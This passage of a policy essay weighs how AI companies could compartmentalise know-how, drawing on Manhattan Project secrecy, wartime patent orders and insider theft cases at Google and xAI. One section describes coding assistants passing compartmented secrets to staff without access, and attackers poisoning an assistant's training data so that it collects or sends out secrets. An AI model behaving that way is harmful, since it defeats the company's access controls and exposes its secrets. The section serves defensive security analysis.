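Public rules on access inside AI companies mostly concern model weights. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security levels from RAND's 2024 scale, which covers weights. In May 2025, Anthropic specified that the security standard for its strongest models did not cover sophisticated insiders, whom compartments are supposed to restrain. The term meant people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

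The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and programs that need it, and to review that access at least every six months. They also agree to check the backgrounds of staff who could reach the weights. These commitments apply need-to-know and vetting to the weights, which are only one part of an AI project.

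California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Developers choose the method, and they may black out passages of the framework to protect trade secrets or their own security.

Neither the European code nor the Californian law requires a company to divide its algorithmic insights among separate groups. A developer could comply with both and still give every researcher the full training recipe. Weights get more emphasis for practical reasons. An inspector can find out where a file is and who can open it, whereas a rule about insights would have to define what counts as an insight and how many people may know it, which depends on how many the work requires. Each company therefore decides for itself whether and how to divide know-how,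 the part of the proposal that hinders researchers most.

### What outsiders can check

To judge how well a company has divided its know-how, an outsider would need to know how many people have access to each important insight and how many have access to all of them. Amodei said "a very small number" in 2023, which could mean three people or thirty. Using the earlier illustrative figures, the yearly chance of losing everything through them would be 0.3% with three people and 3% with thirty. Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor the reports on OpenAI's tents give these numbers of people.

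Companies have a good reason not to describe their compartments, since a description would help a spy decide whom to approach. Amodei pointed out to Patel that this secrecy also weakens the incentive to improve security, because AI companies can compete for recruits by publishing safety research but have to do much of their security work quietly. He hoped people would instead hold visible leaks against a company, which would help, though it would favour companies that fail to notice their leaks.

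METR has gone a little further and obtained SOC 2 Type I certification through a common kind of security audit. The auditor checks whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II audit would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, but even that would reveal little about conversations, where METR expects many of its slips.

A company could let outside inspectors count the names on its access lists without showing them what the lists protect. Anthropic has committed to bringing in independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work. Evaluators inside the company could compare the lists with what employees can actually open, and ask how many people who have left knew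 more than one compartment.

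## What does wartime secrecy show about its protection and its cost?

Outsiders can't see an AI company's access lists, but they can read most of the records of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US government has declassified all 36 volumes of the project's official history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Historians also have Soviet archives and decoded Soviet cables, so they can compare the information the project tried to keep separate with what the Soviet Union learned.

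### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered compartmentalization "the very heart of security", as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *The Manhattan Project*. Workers learned only what they needed for their task and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project.

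The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. Turnover was constant, and Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Most of them built or ran the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the explosive form of uranium, and at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium.

These workers heard that the job was urgent, but few knew what it was, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. At one Oak Ridge plant, operators watched meters and turned dials without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium. Many employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

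Factory work was easy to divide because an operator could keep a gauge's needle in the right place without knowing what it measured. The workers' ignorance also made turnover less of a security risk. A fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and hardly any of them knew what the site was for.

The purpose was harder to keep from people who knew some science. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection, a man whom recruiters approached at Princeton in 1943 recalled that they wouldn't tell him what the work was. Friends in classified jobs wouldn't either, but they suggested that he look through recent chemistry journals. He started that night and came across the discovery of nuclear fission.

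At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer won an exception to the secrecy rules. He insisted that his senior scientists needed weekly talks and other exchanges to solve difficult problems, and they could speak fairly freely on the site. His deputy, Edward Condon, still feared that the rules would cut the laboratory off from the rest of the project. Condon resigned in April 1943, complaining that Oppenheimer had to work with "three hands tied" behind his back, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early organisation.

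Events in the summer of 1944 supported Oppenheimer. The laboratory had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another. But the first plutonium from a reactor contained an impurity that would start the reaction too early, so the bomb would fizzle. The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly from all sides. This needed theorists, metallurgists and explosives engineers to work together, so Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the problem and merged several of its divisions into mixed groups. They tested a working device about a year later, which is hard to imagine if each group had known only its own part.

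### What the spies could reach

At least four Soviet agents worked at Los Alamos. Freethought Blogs' *History is not known until the bodies are buried* (2020) names them as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer.

Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist, had the widest access. He joined the British bomb work in 1941 and came to Los Alamos with the British delegation in 1944. He attended the laboratory's conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that he gave the Soviet Union key information on implosion and a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions.

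Hall was a 19-year-old physicist when he passed on the secret of implosion, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. Greenglass, an Army machinist who made parts for the implosion experiments, passed on rough sketches of the moulds for the explosives. The sketches showed far less than Fuchs's material.

Fuchs is a clear case of the integrator problem. To calculate how an implosion would behave, a theorist needs the dimensions, the materials and other groups' measurements, and that same information lets him describe the bomb to someone else. Fuchs had also moved from one part of the work to the next for years and remembered all of it. The project could have given him less information only by assigning some of his calculations to people who knew less about the design.

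But Hall and Greenglass were not integrators. Hall could betray implosion because the basic idea can be explained in a sentence or two. Greenglass had access only to his own part of the work, which does seem to have limited the damage. A second and third spy also helped the Soviet Union check what the first one said.

These cases allow a rough check on the earlier calculations, which assumed that each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year. By the end of the war, Los Alamos had been running for a little more than two years and had over 2,500 people. Four spies among 2,500 people in that time is about 0.07% per person per year. The real rate was higher, since the laboratory started small and some spies may have escaped detection. Even at 0.07%, a staff of 2,500 has an 83% chance of producing at least one spy in a given year.

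A smaller circle would have reduced the risk of spying but not eliminated it. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that only about 150 people in the country would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it", according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. At the same rate, a group of 150 has a 10% chance of producing a spy in one year and a 27% chance over three years.

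Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and opened letters, but they did not catch any of the spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). They were busy with other cases. According to the official history, there were about 100 cases of suspected espionage and more than 1,500 in which project information reached unauthorised people, or about one leak for every 320 people who worked on the bomb. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Careless talk can be traced in this way, but Fuchs, one of the spies, was much harder to detect because his job gave him a good reason to see the material he passed on.

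*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how the laboratory's documents were collected in one place. The library kept them in a vault with armed guards. After the war, the man who decided which documents to declassify got tired of walking there, so he had them all copied and put the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed that he would use a mathematical constant as a combination, tried the first digits of *e* on one cabinet, and found that they opened all nine.

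### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved it months or even years. Dean estimated that Fuchs's spying saved it between one and two years. But in a discussion under *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, Wellerstein (2013) leans towards thinking that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time anyway.

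They disagree partly because the time saved by spying depends on which task took longest. Wellerstein thinks the main obstacle was a shortage of good uranium ore, which design drawings could not fix. For example, a country might work on the design and the fuel at the same time, needing three years for the design and four for the fuel. Spies who saved it two years on the design would not get it a bomb any sooner, because it would still need four years for the fuel.

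Espionage may have shortened the work on fuel too. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, decided to follow the same route as the Manhattan Project, according to The New York Review of Books. The Americans hadn't known which route would work, so they paid for two huge uranium plants based on different methods, added a third method when neither was good enough alone, and gave up on a fourth. Someone who knows those results can avoid the dead ends. But Wellerstein notes that the Soviet programme didn't use its stolen information very efficiently. It seems plausible that espionage saved a year or so, but it could have saved almost no time.

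Everyone could see from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, so the most important information didn't have to be stolen. Stalin authorised a crash programme immediately afterwards.

### What the divisions did keep secret

Germany seems to have learned little about the Manhattan Project. British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists when they heard about Hiroshima, and Wellerstein thinks their surprise was genuine. Some suspected that the announcement was propaganda. However, the German army had reviewed the prospects for a bomb in early 1942, before the Manhattan Project existed, and decided that it would cost too much and come too late. Secrecy therefore can't explain why Germany made no serious attempt to build one, though at most it removed a reason to reconsider.

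The Manhattan Project's existence was harder to hide than the details of its work. Atomic energy appeared in the American press during the war, and many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that the Army was working on a new weapon that used it. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgii Flerov realised there was a secret programme because articles on fission had stopped appearing. Wellerstein thinks the project's existence wasn't hard to guess once someone wondered about it, and that Groves was lucky so few people did.

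Dividing the knowledge worked best on the factory workers, who were the largest group. Hundreds of thousands of people passed through Oak Ridge and Hanford, and without the divisions, any of them could have told a friend, a reporter or a foreign agent what the factories were making. The protection was weakest at Los Alamos, where a small fraction of the staff held most of the knowledge about the bomb's design.

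### What secrecy cost the project

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, complained that secrecy had slowed the work. He and his allies pressed this argument hardest in late 1945, when many scientists were campaigning against continued secrecy, so they had a reason to emphasise the delay. But other participants later said that the American programme had suffered from too much secrecy too early, before Groves took over.

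Nobody has shown how many months compartmentalisation added to the Manhattan Project. Even a short delay would have mattered, because the project only just managed to produce three bombs by the summer of 1945. Yet it did its main work in about three years, still the fastest of any nuclear weapons programme. Compartmentalisation didn't prevent that speed, though the project also had top priority for labour and materials.

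Feynman recalls that before Los Alamos opened, his group leader sent him to Chicago to learn each team's problem in detail. When one team explained a calculation it had been stuck on for three months, he suggested another method, and someone solved it within half an hour. He could help because he was allowed to ask about everyone's work.

The most serious example was at Oak Ridge, where workers kept getting their measurements of the enriched uranium wrong despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to inspect the plant. The Army objected because its policy was to keep everything Los Alamos knew in one place, but it eventually let him go. There he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, because they did not know it could be dangerous.

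The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a small fraction of that amount in solution can start a reaction and kill the people nearby. Nobody at Oak Ridge knew enough to ask Los Alamos about this. Segrè discovered the problem only because he had come to Oak Ridge for another reason.

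Feynman then inspected the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the stack on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow safety rules reliably unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility if they didn't. For example, staff who knew only the limit for each room could obey it and still build two stacks a few inches apart, on either side of a wall. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant.

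Feynman also took over a team of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had spent nine months punching numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant, and had completed three problems. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the numbers meant. They began working at night and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

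Knowing the purpose of their work can't explain all of the soldiers' ninefold increase in output. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the team, and the soldiers had started to run two or three problems through the machines at once. If running several problems at once doubled or tripled their output, the other changes together account for a factor of three to four and a half. But the soldiers may have found some of the new methods because they understood the work, so the effects are difficult to separate.

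These stories come from one man, who told them long afterwards for laughs, and they tend to end with him outwitting an official. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. His account of the danger there is also technically sound, since water does have this effect on enriched uranium. An AI project could make the same kind of mistake if it hid a model's dangerous abilities from the engineers who run the test machines, because they would then have no reason to isolate those machines properly.

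The soldiers worked harder because they learned that they were helping to win the war, but telling people the purpose of their work also carries a risk. Fuchs later confessed that he decided to inform the Soviet Union when he learned the purpose of the British work, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

Wartime patent secrecy provides better data. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could stop processing a patent application and order the inventor to keep it secret. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent, and soon also faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

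*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the benefits and harms of wartime secrecy orders on inventions. It excludes the Manhattan Project's own patents, which stayed secret for much longer. The orders stopped inventors from publishing but did not divide a project among groups, so the study provides evidence on only part of what compartments do. Its advantage is that it covers thousands of cases and has others to compare them with.

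To look for leaks, Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He counted how often the words were used each year in the text of other patents and in scanned books. Until 1945, use of the words from secret patents grew no faster than use of the others. Once the secrecy orders ended, their use jumped and stayed higher. Words from 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in the books. Gross concludes that the orders were fairly effective at keeping the inventions out of public view.

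That is good evidence about publication and careless disclosure, but not about spying. A count of words in books would not have detected Fuchs's reports to Moscow.

Secrecy's effect on later invention is harder to measure, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, and other inventors would have built on those more anyway. Gross therefore made use of differences in how long patents stayed secret. Because the orders ended together, a patent filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret only for months. He compared each with other patents of the same type and year, and counted the later patents that cited it, as a sign that someone had developed the idea further. For inventors outside the government's main research programme, short secrecy made a patent nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than long secrecy did.

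Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later patents cited formerly secret and non-secret patents about equally, so the ideas weren't lost for good, but the inventions that should have followed soonest never appeared. Companies that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same field afterwards. This lasted until at least 1960 and mainly affected small firms.

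Gross found no such loss of citations for firms that held government research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This suggests a project can avoid much of the harm from secrecy if it lets people share a secret with those who can use it. But the contractors, unlike most other firms, also had a customer for their secret inventions, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

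Secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could have an order issued, but all four had to agree to lift it. Getting that agreement took two to six months, and officials tended to "play it safe". In one large set of records, they had lifted only 311 of 4,837 orders individually. An AI project that copied this procedure would soon have compartments full of methods its competitors already knew. The law Congress passed in 1951 is a better model. Orders now last one year unless an agency renews them, and inventors can appeal.

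### What takes the place of the factories in AI?

The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's cost and Los Alamos for about 4%. A country with every drawing from Los Alamos still needed uranium, years of construction and an enormous amount of money. If Wellerstein is right, a lack of fuel delayed the Soviet bomb more than the secrecy of the design did.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power, since advanced chips and large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. Without them, a small group as skilled as Fuchs at stealing secrets would be little closer to training its own frontier model than to building a bomb.

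However, the comparison between the bomb project and an AGI project fails for the finished product. Every bomb needs its own fuel, and Hanford got only 225 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium it processed. A thief who steals an AI model's weights can copy them as often as they like for the price of a hard drive, though the copies still need computers to run on.

Better methods also reduce the computing power that a rival needs. At the rate given earlier for language models, the computing power needed would fall more than sixtyfold in four years, the time between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. A leaked method can thus reduce the computing hardware a rival has to build. Fuchs's drawings of the bomb could not shrink the Soviet plants in the same way, because a better design might be lighter or use its fuel more efficiently but would still need uranium or plutonium.

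Some rivals of an AGI project already have the computers they would need, because companies and governments buy chips for many purposes. Others can rent computers by the hour, whereas nobody could rent a plutonium plant like Hanford during the war. If a rival has enough computers, the missing know-how may be the slowest part of its work, so a leak could save it more time than leaks from the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union. A leak might save no time for a rival that lacks the computers.

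An AI company also employs different kinds of people from the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project's compartments worked best for factory workers, who could do their jobs without understanding them. The people who make an AI company's chips and build its data centres mostly work for other firms and never learn its training methods. The people who do learn them are researchers and engineers, and their work is much more like that at Los Alamos. An AI company therefore most needs compartments for the kind of work where Groves had to relax them and where the spies succeeded.

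It would also have to rely on weaker controls than his. Los Alamos was an isolated town behind a fence, and its censors once removed a shopping list from a letter by Feynman's wife because they took it for code. The official history attributes people's discretion largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. An AI company can ask for loyalty, but its employees live off site and may work for a competitor next year.

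## How do insiders, spies and departing staff get past the divisions?

The specialists RAND consulted considered human intelligence the greatest threat to algorithmic insights. Human intelligence means any way of getting secrets through people, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, planting someone in a job, or drawing someone out in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count employees letting something slip at a party or in a conference talk as a major risk that technical controls alone can't remove.

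The specialists thought that even the weakest class of attacker, a lone amateur, could exploit an exposed password, a badly configured system, a trusting employee, a former employee or tampered open-source software. These routes take little skill because they rely on mistakes by people inside the organisation. Compartments limit the damage each mistake does, though they don't prevent it. An exposed password opens one compartment instead of five, unless it belongs to an administrator.

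Eavesdropping is a bigger threat to insights than to model weights. A spy who wants the weights might bug an office to learn who controls the servers, but would still have to copy an enormous file. A secret that fits in a few sentences may be stolen just by recording a conversation. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where a company can't control who is listening.

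The ratings show what experts think attackers could do, not how often they do it. Court cases and news reports give some idea of how often, but they cover only people who were caught or accused.

### AI assistants that have read every compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with access to much of the code, and systems that automate research, may reveal compartmented information to people without permission to see it. Security staff at leading AI companies increasingly worry about this. For instance, Dr. Chen, the data specialist in RAND's example, can't open the training group's files, but she may still learn what is in them if she can question a program with access to them.

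Suppose Dr. Chen asks an assistant why her model trains so slowly on a new mixture of text. A good assistant searches the code, finds the part of the recipe that handles such text, and explains the problem. She hasn't opened a forbidden file, and may not realise that the answer came from one. The access records show only that the assistant read the file, which it may do hundreds of times a day.

The earlier illustrative figures gave a 0.5% yearly chance of losing everything with five integrators. If 1,000 employees can question an assistant that has read all the compartments, each of them could in principle obtain everything, and the risk could approach the 63% of a company with no compartments. That figure is an upper limit because most employees would never ask the right questions, but an intruder who took over one ordinary account could ask them deliberately.

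The company can restrict the AI assistant to files that its user may open. This applies Bell and LaPadula's rule to the user instead of the program, and it works as long as the assistant looks up the files anew for each question. It fails if the company has trained the assistant on all its code, because the assistant's weights then mix information from every compartment. Under Denning's rule, such a model would carry every compartment's label, so hardly anyone would be allowed to use it.

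The company would therefore need a separate assistant for each compartment, or one trained on none of the secret work. Either would be worse at finding faults caused by the combination of the data and the recipe. Compartments already prevent staff from helping each other find such faults.

An attacker can also cause deliberate leaks by tampering with an assistant's training data so that it later collects secrets or sends them out. This could reach more teams than a spy service can by recruiting people one at a time, because the same corrupted assistant might work with every team at once.

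### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps AI run efficiently in Google's data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job entitled him to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that manages it, and the AI models that run there.

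From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. These concerned the GPU systems, Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

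Google's systems recorded employees' network activity, but the company took 19 months from an engineer's first upload of stolen files to discover the theft. In early December 2023 it noticed a new batch that he had uploaded from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and only then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier files. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had already downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

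The two sides disagreed about how well Google had divided this information. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the secrets had access to them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labels (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

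Both sides had a reason to describe the access as they did, because information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The jury convicted Ding, so it must have thought Google had protected some of the documents well enough. But it did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). If 160,000 people could indeed read a document, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, about 160 would leak it in an average year.

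Tighter compartments would have reduced the loss. At least three of the indictment's seven categories of secrets concerned TPUs, while Ding worked on GPU software, so a boundary between the two could have kept the TPU designs from him. But his start-up planned to build software for managing clusters of AI chips, and Google could hardly have kept that knowledge from him because it was close to what he was employed to work on. Google could, however, have checked his earlier transfers as soon as it caught him in December, instead of accepting his signed statement.

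Ding seems to have acted for himself. The jury also found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage, but in August 2026 the judge threw them out for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven counts of trade secret theft remain, and he is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

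Nobody has shown how much the theft helped anyone. Prosecutors argued that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, while his lawyers said he never used them or passed them on.

### One of the first engineers at xAI

Xuechen Li had even wider access. He joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. In its lawsuit, xAI says he had access to components across all its technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. The data allegedly included xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

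xAI noticed the upload in a routine security check, by its own account in NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* (2025). The company also says that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. At a hearing in September 2025, his lawyer raised his right not to incriminate himself.

Compartments would have been hard to set up at xAI in early 2024. When 20 people build everything, each needs to see much of it, so most are integrators. A company can narrow its first engineers' access as it grows, which reduces what they can copy later. It can also require a second person to approve any copying of the whole code base. Neither measure affects what the first engineers already remember.

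On 2 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. It also required him to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. But deleting files could not remove what he had learned in 17 months of building the system.

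Proving that a competitor had used stolen code would also be difficult. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a court might be unable to tell whether a piece of code contributed to one of a finished model's abilities unless it had the competitor's training data, weights and development records. Courts can therefore more easily punish someone for taking the files than stop others from benefiting from them.

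### What access lists for files leave open

A spy could also hide a microphone in an executive conference room, where access lists for files offer no protection. Executives may discuss several projects at one meeting, so a single recording could reveal information that the company otherwise keeps separate. Smaller meetings would limit how much a recording reveals, and banning electronic devices there would address the threat more directly.

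Business systems that hold no research can also help a spy get past a company's compartments. Salary records may show whom the company values most, and internal messages may show who works on which project, so the spy learns whom to approach.

### Know-how that leaves legally

Know-how can also reach a competitor without theft, when someone who has it changes jobs. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, in summer 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab lost its fourth co-founder within a year. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

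Departing staff may leave every file behind and still be useful to their new employers. A contract can require them to protect a company's secrets and keep no documents, as Ding's with Google did, but a researcher who has watched a method fail at one company will avoid it at the next without mentioning it to anyone. Kwa's team at MIRI could not tell which of its ideas came from Soares, and a researcher who changes jobs would have the same trouble separating a former employer's secrets from ordinary experience.

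Ordinary turnover could spread a secret much faster than leaks do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten employees moves to a competitor each year. If 20 people know the training recipe, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them makes such a move within a year, compared with the 2% chance of a leak in the earlier calculation. However, not everyone who leaves would use what they know.

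Compartments help because each person who leaves takes only one part of the know-how. Suppose a quarter of those who leave join the same competitor. If 100 people all know everything, the chance that the competitor hires at least one of them within a year is 92%. With five compartments of 20 and no integrators, the chance that it hires someone from every compartment within a year is 1%. That chance rises to 29% over three years, because the competitor keeps what its earlier recruits brought. Compartments can delay the loss by some years, and by then part of the know-how is out of date. The delay is shorter if a whole team leaves together or an integrator leaves.

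A court is unlikely to stop such moves. xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. In June 2026 the judge dismissed the suit for good, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI had objected that OpenAI asked about past projects when considering where Li would fit best. The judge called this a routine part of hiring and worried that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

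In that suit, xAI alleged that a senior finance executive had taken its confidential plan for expanding its data centres to OpenAI, where he managed chip purchases, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. The court dismissed the suit, so this remains an allegation. But a company that divides only its research would leave such plans open to anyone in finance who handles the budget.

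Axios reports that Apple is also suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information out of job candidates. If so, the names helped an outsider ask about the projects they were meant to conceal. RAND recommends keeping the list of code names secret, but former employees still know the names of their own projects and can tell a new employer which questions to ask.

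In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to give employees only the access their role requires, and to monitor valuable staff more closely when they sell shares, attend interviews or hint that they might resign. Such monitoring might have flagged Li, who sold about $7 million of xAI stock shortly before he quit. But so many people in the industry change jobs that a company monitoring everyone with another offer would be monitoring many honest employees, who might then be more inclined to leave.

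The lawyers also recommend that each person who leaves sign a sworn statement that they have kept nothing. Ding signed a similar statement, which was false. The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is that Li broke his confidentiality agreement and his departure certificate. Such statements make it easier to sue afterwards and may remind an honest person to delete old files, but they don't prevent theft.

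### What armed forces have that companies lack

Turnover alone doesn't make secrecy impossible. Armed forces and intelligence services also lose experienced people every year, yet they keep many secrets for decades. Most people who leave understand why the secrets matter and don't talk about them. AI researchers might do the same if they thought a leak could put a dangerous system in the wrong hands. Success is hard to measure, though, because the public rarely hears about secrets that were kept, and spies can go uncaught, as the atomic spies at Los Alamos did during the war.

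Governments have several advantages over companies in protecting secrets. They vet people before granting a clearance and can withdraw it. They can prosecute someone for telling an unauthorised person a classified fact, even if no file changes hands. The duty of secrecy usually lasts for life, even if someone changes jobs.

Companies rely mainly on contracts and trade secret law. Under that law, Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each of seven counts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he received a year less a day, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. A sentence like that may not deter someone who expects to build a valuable company with the stolen files.

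By comparison, an engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches, and pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, the same crime as Ding's. Two cases can't show how courts usually treat such thefts, but they suggest that stealing a defence secret can bring a much heavier penalty. Gong's case also shows that insiders steal defence secrets.

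Weapons designers and AI researchers also differ in where they can go next. A weapons designer who resigns can't lawfully take secrets to a rival country's laboratory, and would probably have to move abroad to try. An AI researcher can join a competitor in the same city, keep the same friends and earn a higher salary, and may see nothing disloyal in it. Even a researcher who would never help a foreign government may talk freely to new colleagues.

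An AI company could copy some of these arrangements. Governments could offer its staff clearances, and the company could pay departing researchers to wait before they join a competitor. At the earlier rate of progress in language models, the computing power needed for a given result falls by almost two-thirds in a year, so a year's wait would make many of a researcher's secrets about efficient training worth much less. Secrets about how to give a model a dangerous ability could stay harmful for far longer, so they would need something closer to the lifelong duty of secrecy that governments impose.

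## Can a determined outsider rebuild what was withheld?

Even if no files leaked and no employees left, a project's methods would not stay secret forever. People without approved access can discover the same methods independently, infer them from how the project's product behaves, train their own model on the product's answers, or combine pieces of information that each look harmless.

### Discovering the same thing

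Between 1970 and 1974, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out how two people who have never met can exchange secret messages. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but American academics had published equivalent methods by 1977, three or four years after GCHQ's researchers found theirs. The gap was much longer for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about it by 1974, but academics did not publish it until 1990.

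How long a secret lasts depends partly on how many people are looking for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of n outside teams has a 5% chance of making a discovery in any month, independently of the others. The project then keeps the discovery to itself for t months with probability 0.95ⁿᵗ, so the secret has a 54% chance of lasting a year with one outside team and a 5% chance with five.

Compartments are therefore most useful for knowledge that nobody else is likely to find soon. In the earlier calculation, dividing the work among five groups cut the yearly chance of losing everything from 9.5% to 0.5%. But five rival teams would find the secret after about four months on average, and over that time the division cuts the risk only from about 3% to 0.2%. If the secret lasted ten years, the division would cut the risk from 63% to 5%.

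A rival that makes the same discovery may guard it just as carefully, so rediscovery does not necessarily lead to misuse. However, the original project does not control the rival's staff or security.

### A bomb designed from open sources

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how well secrecy protected the design of the atomic bomb. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build the bomb. The laboratory hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, but Pipkorn later left and Robert Selden joined.

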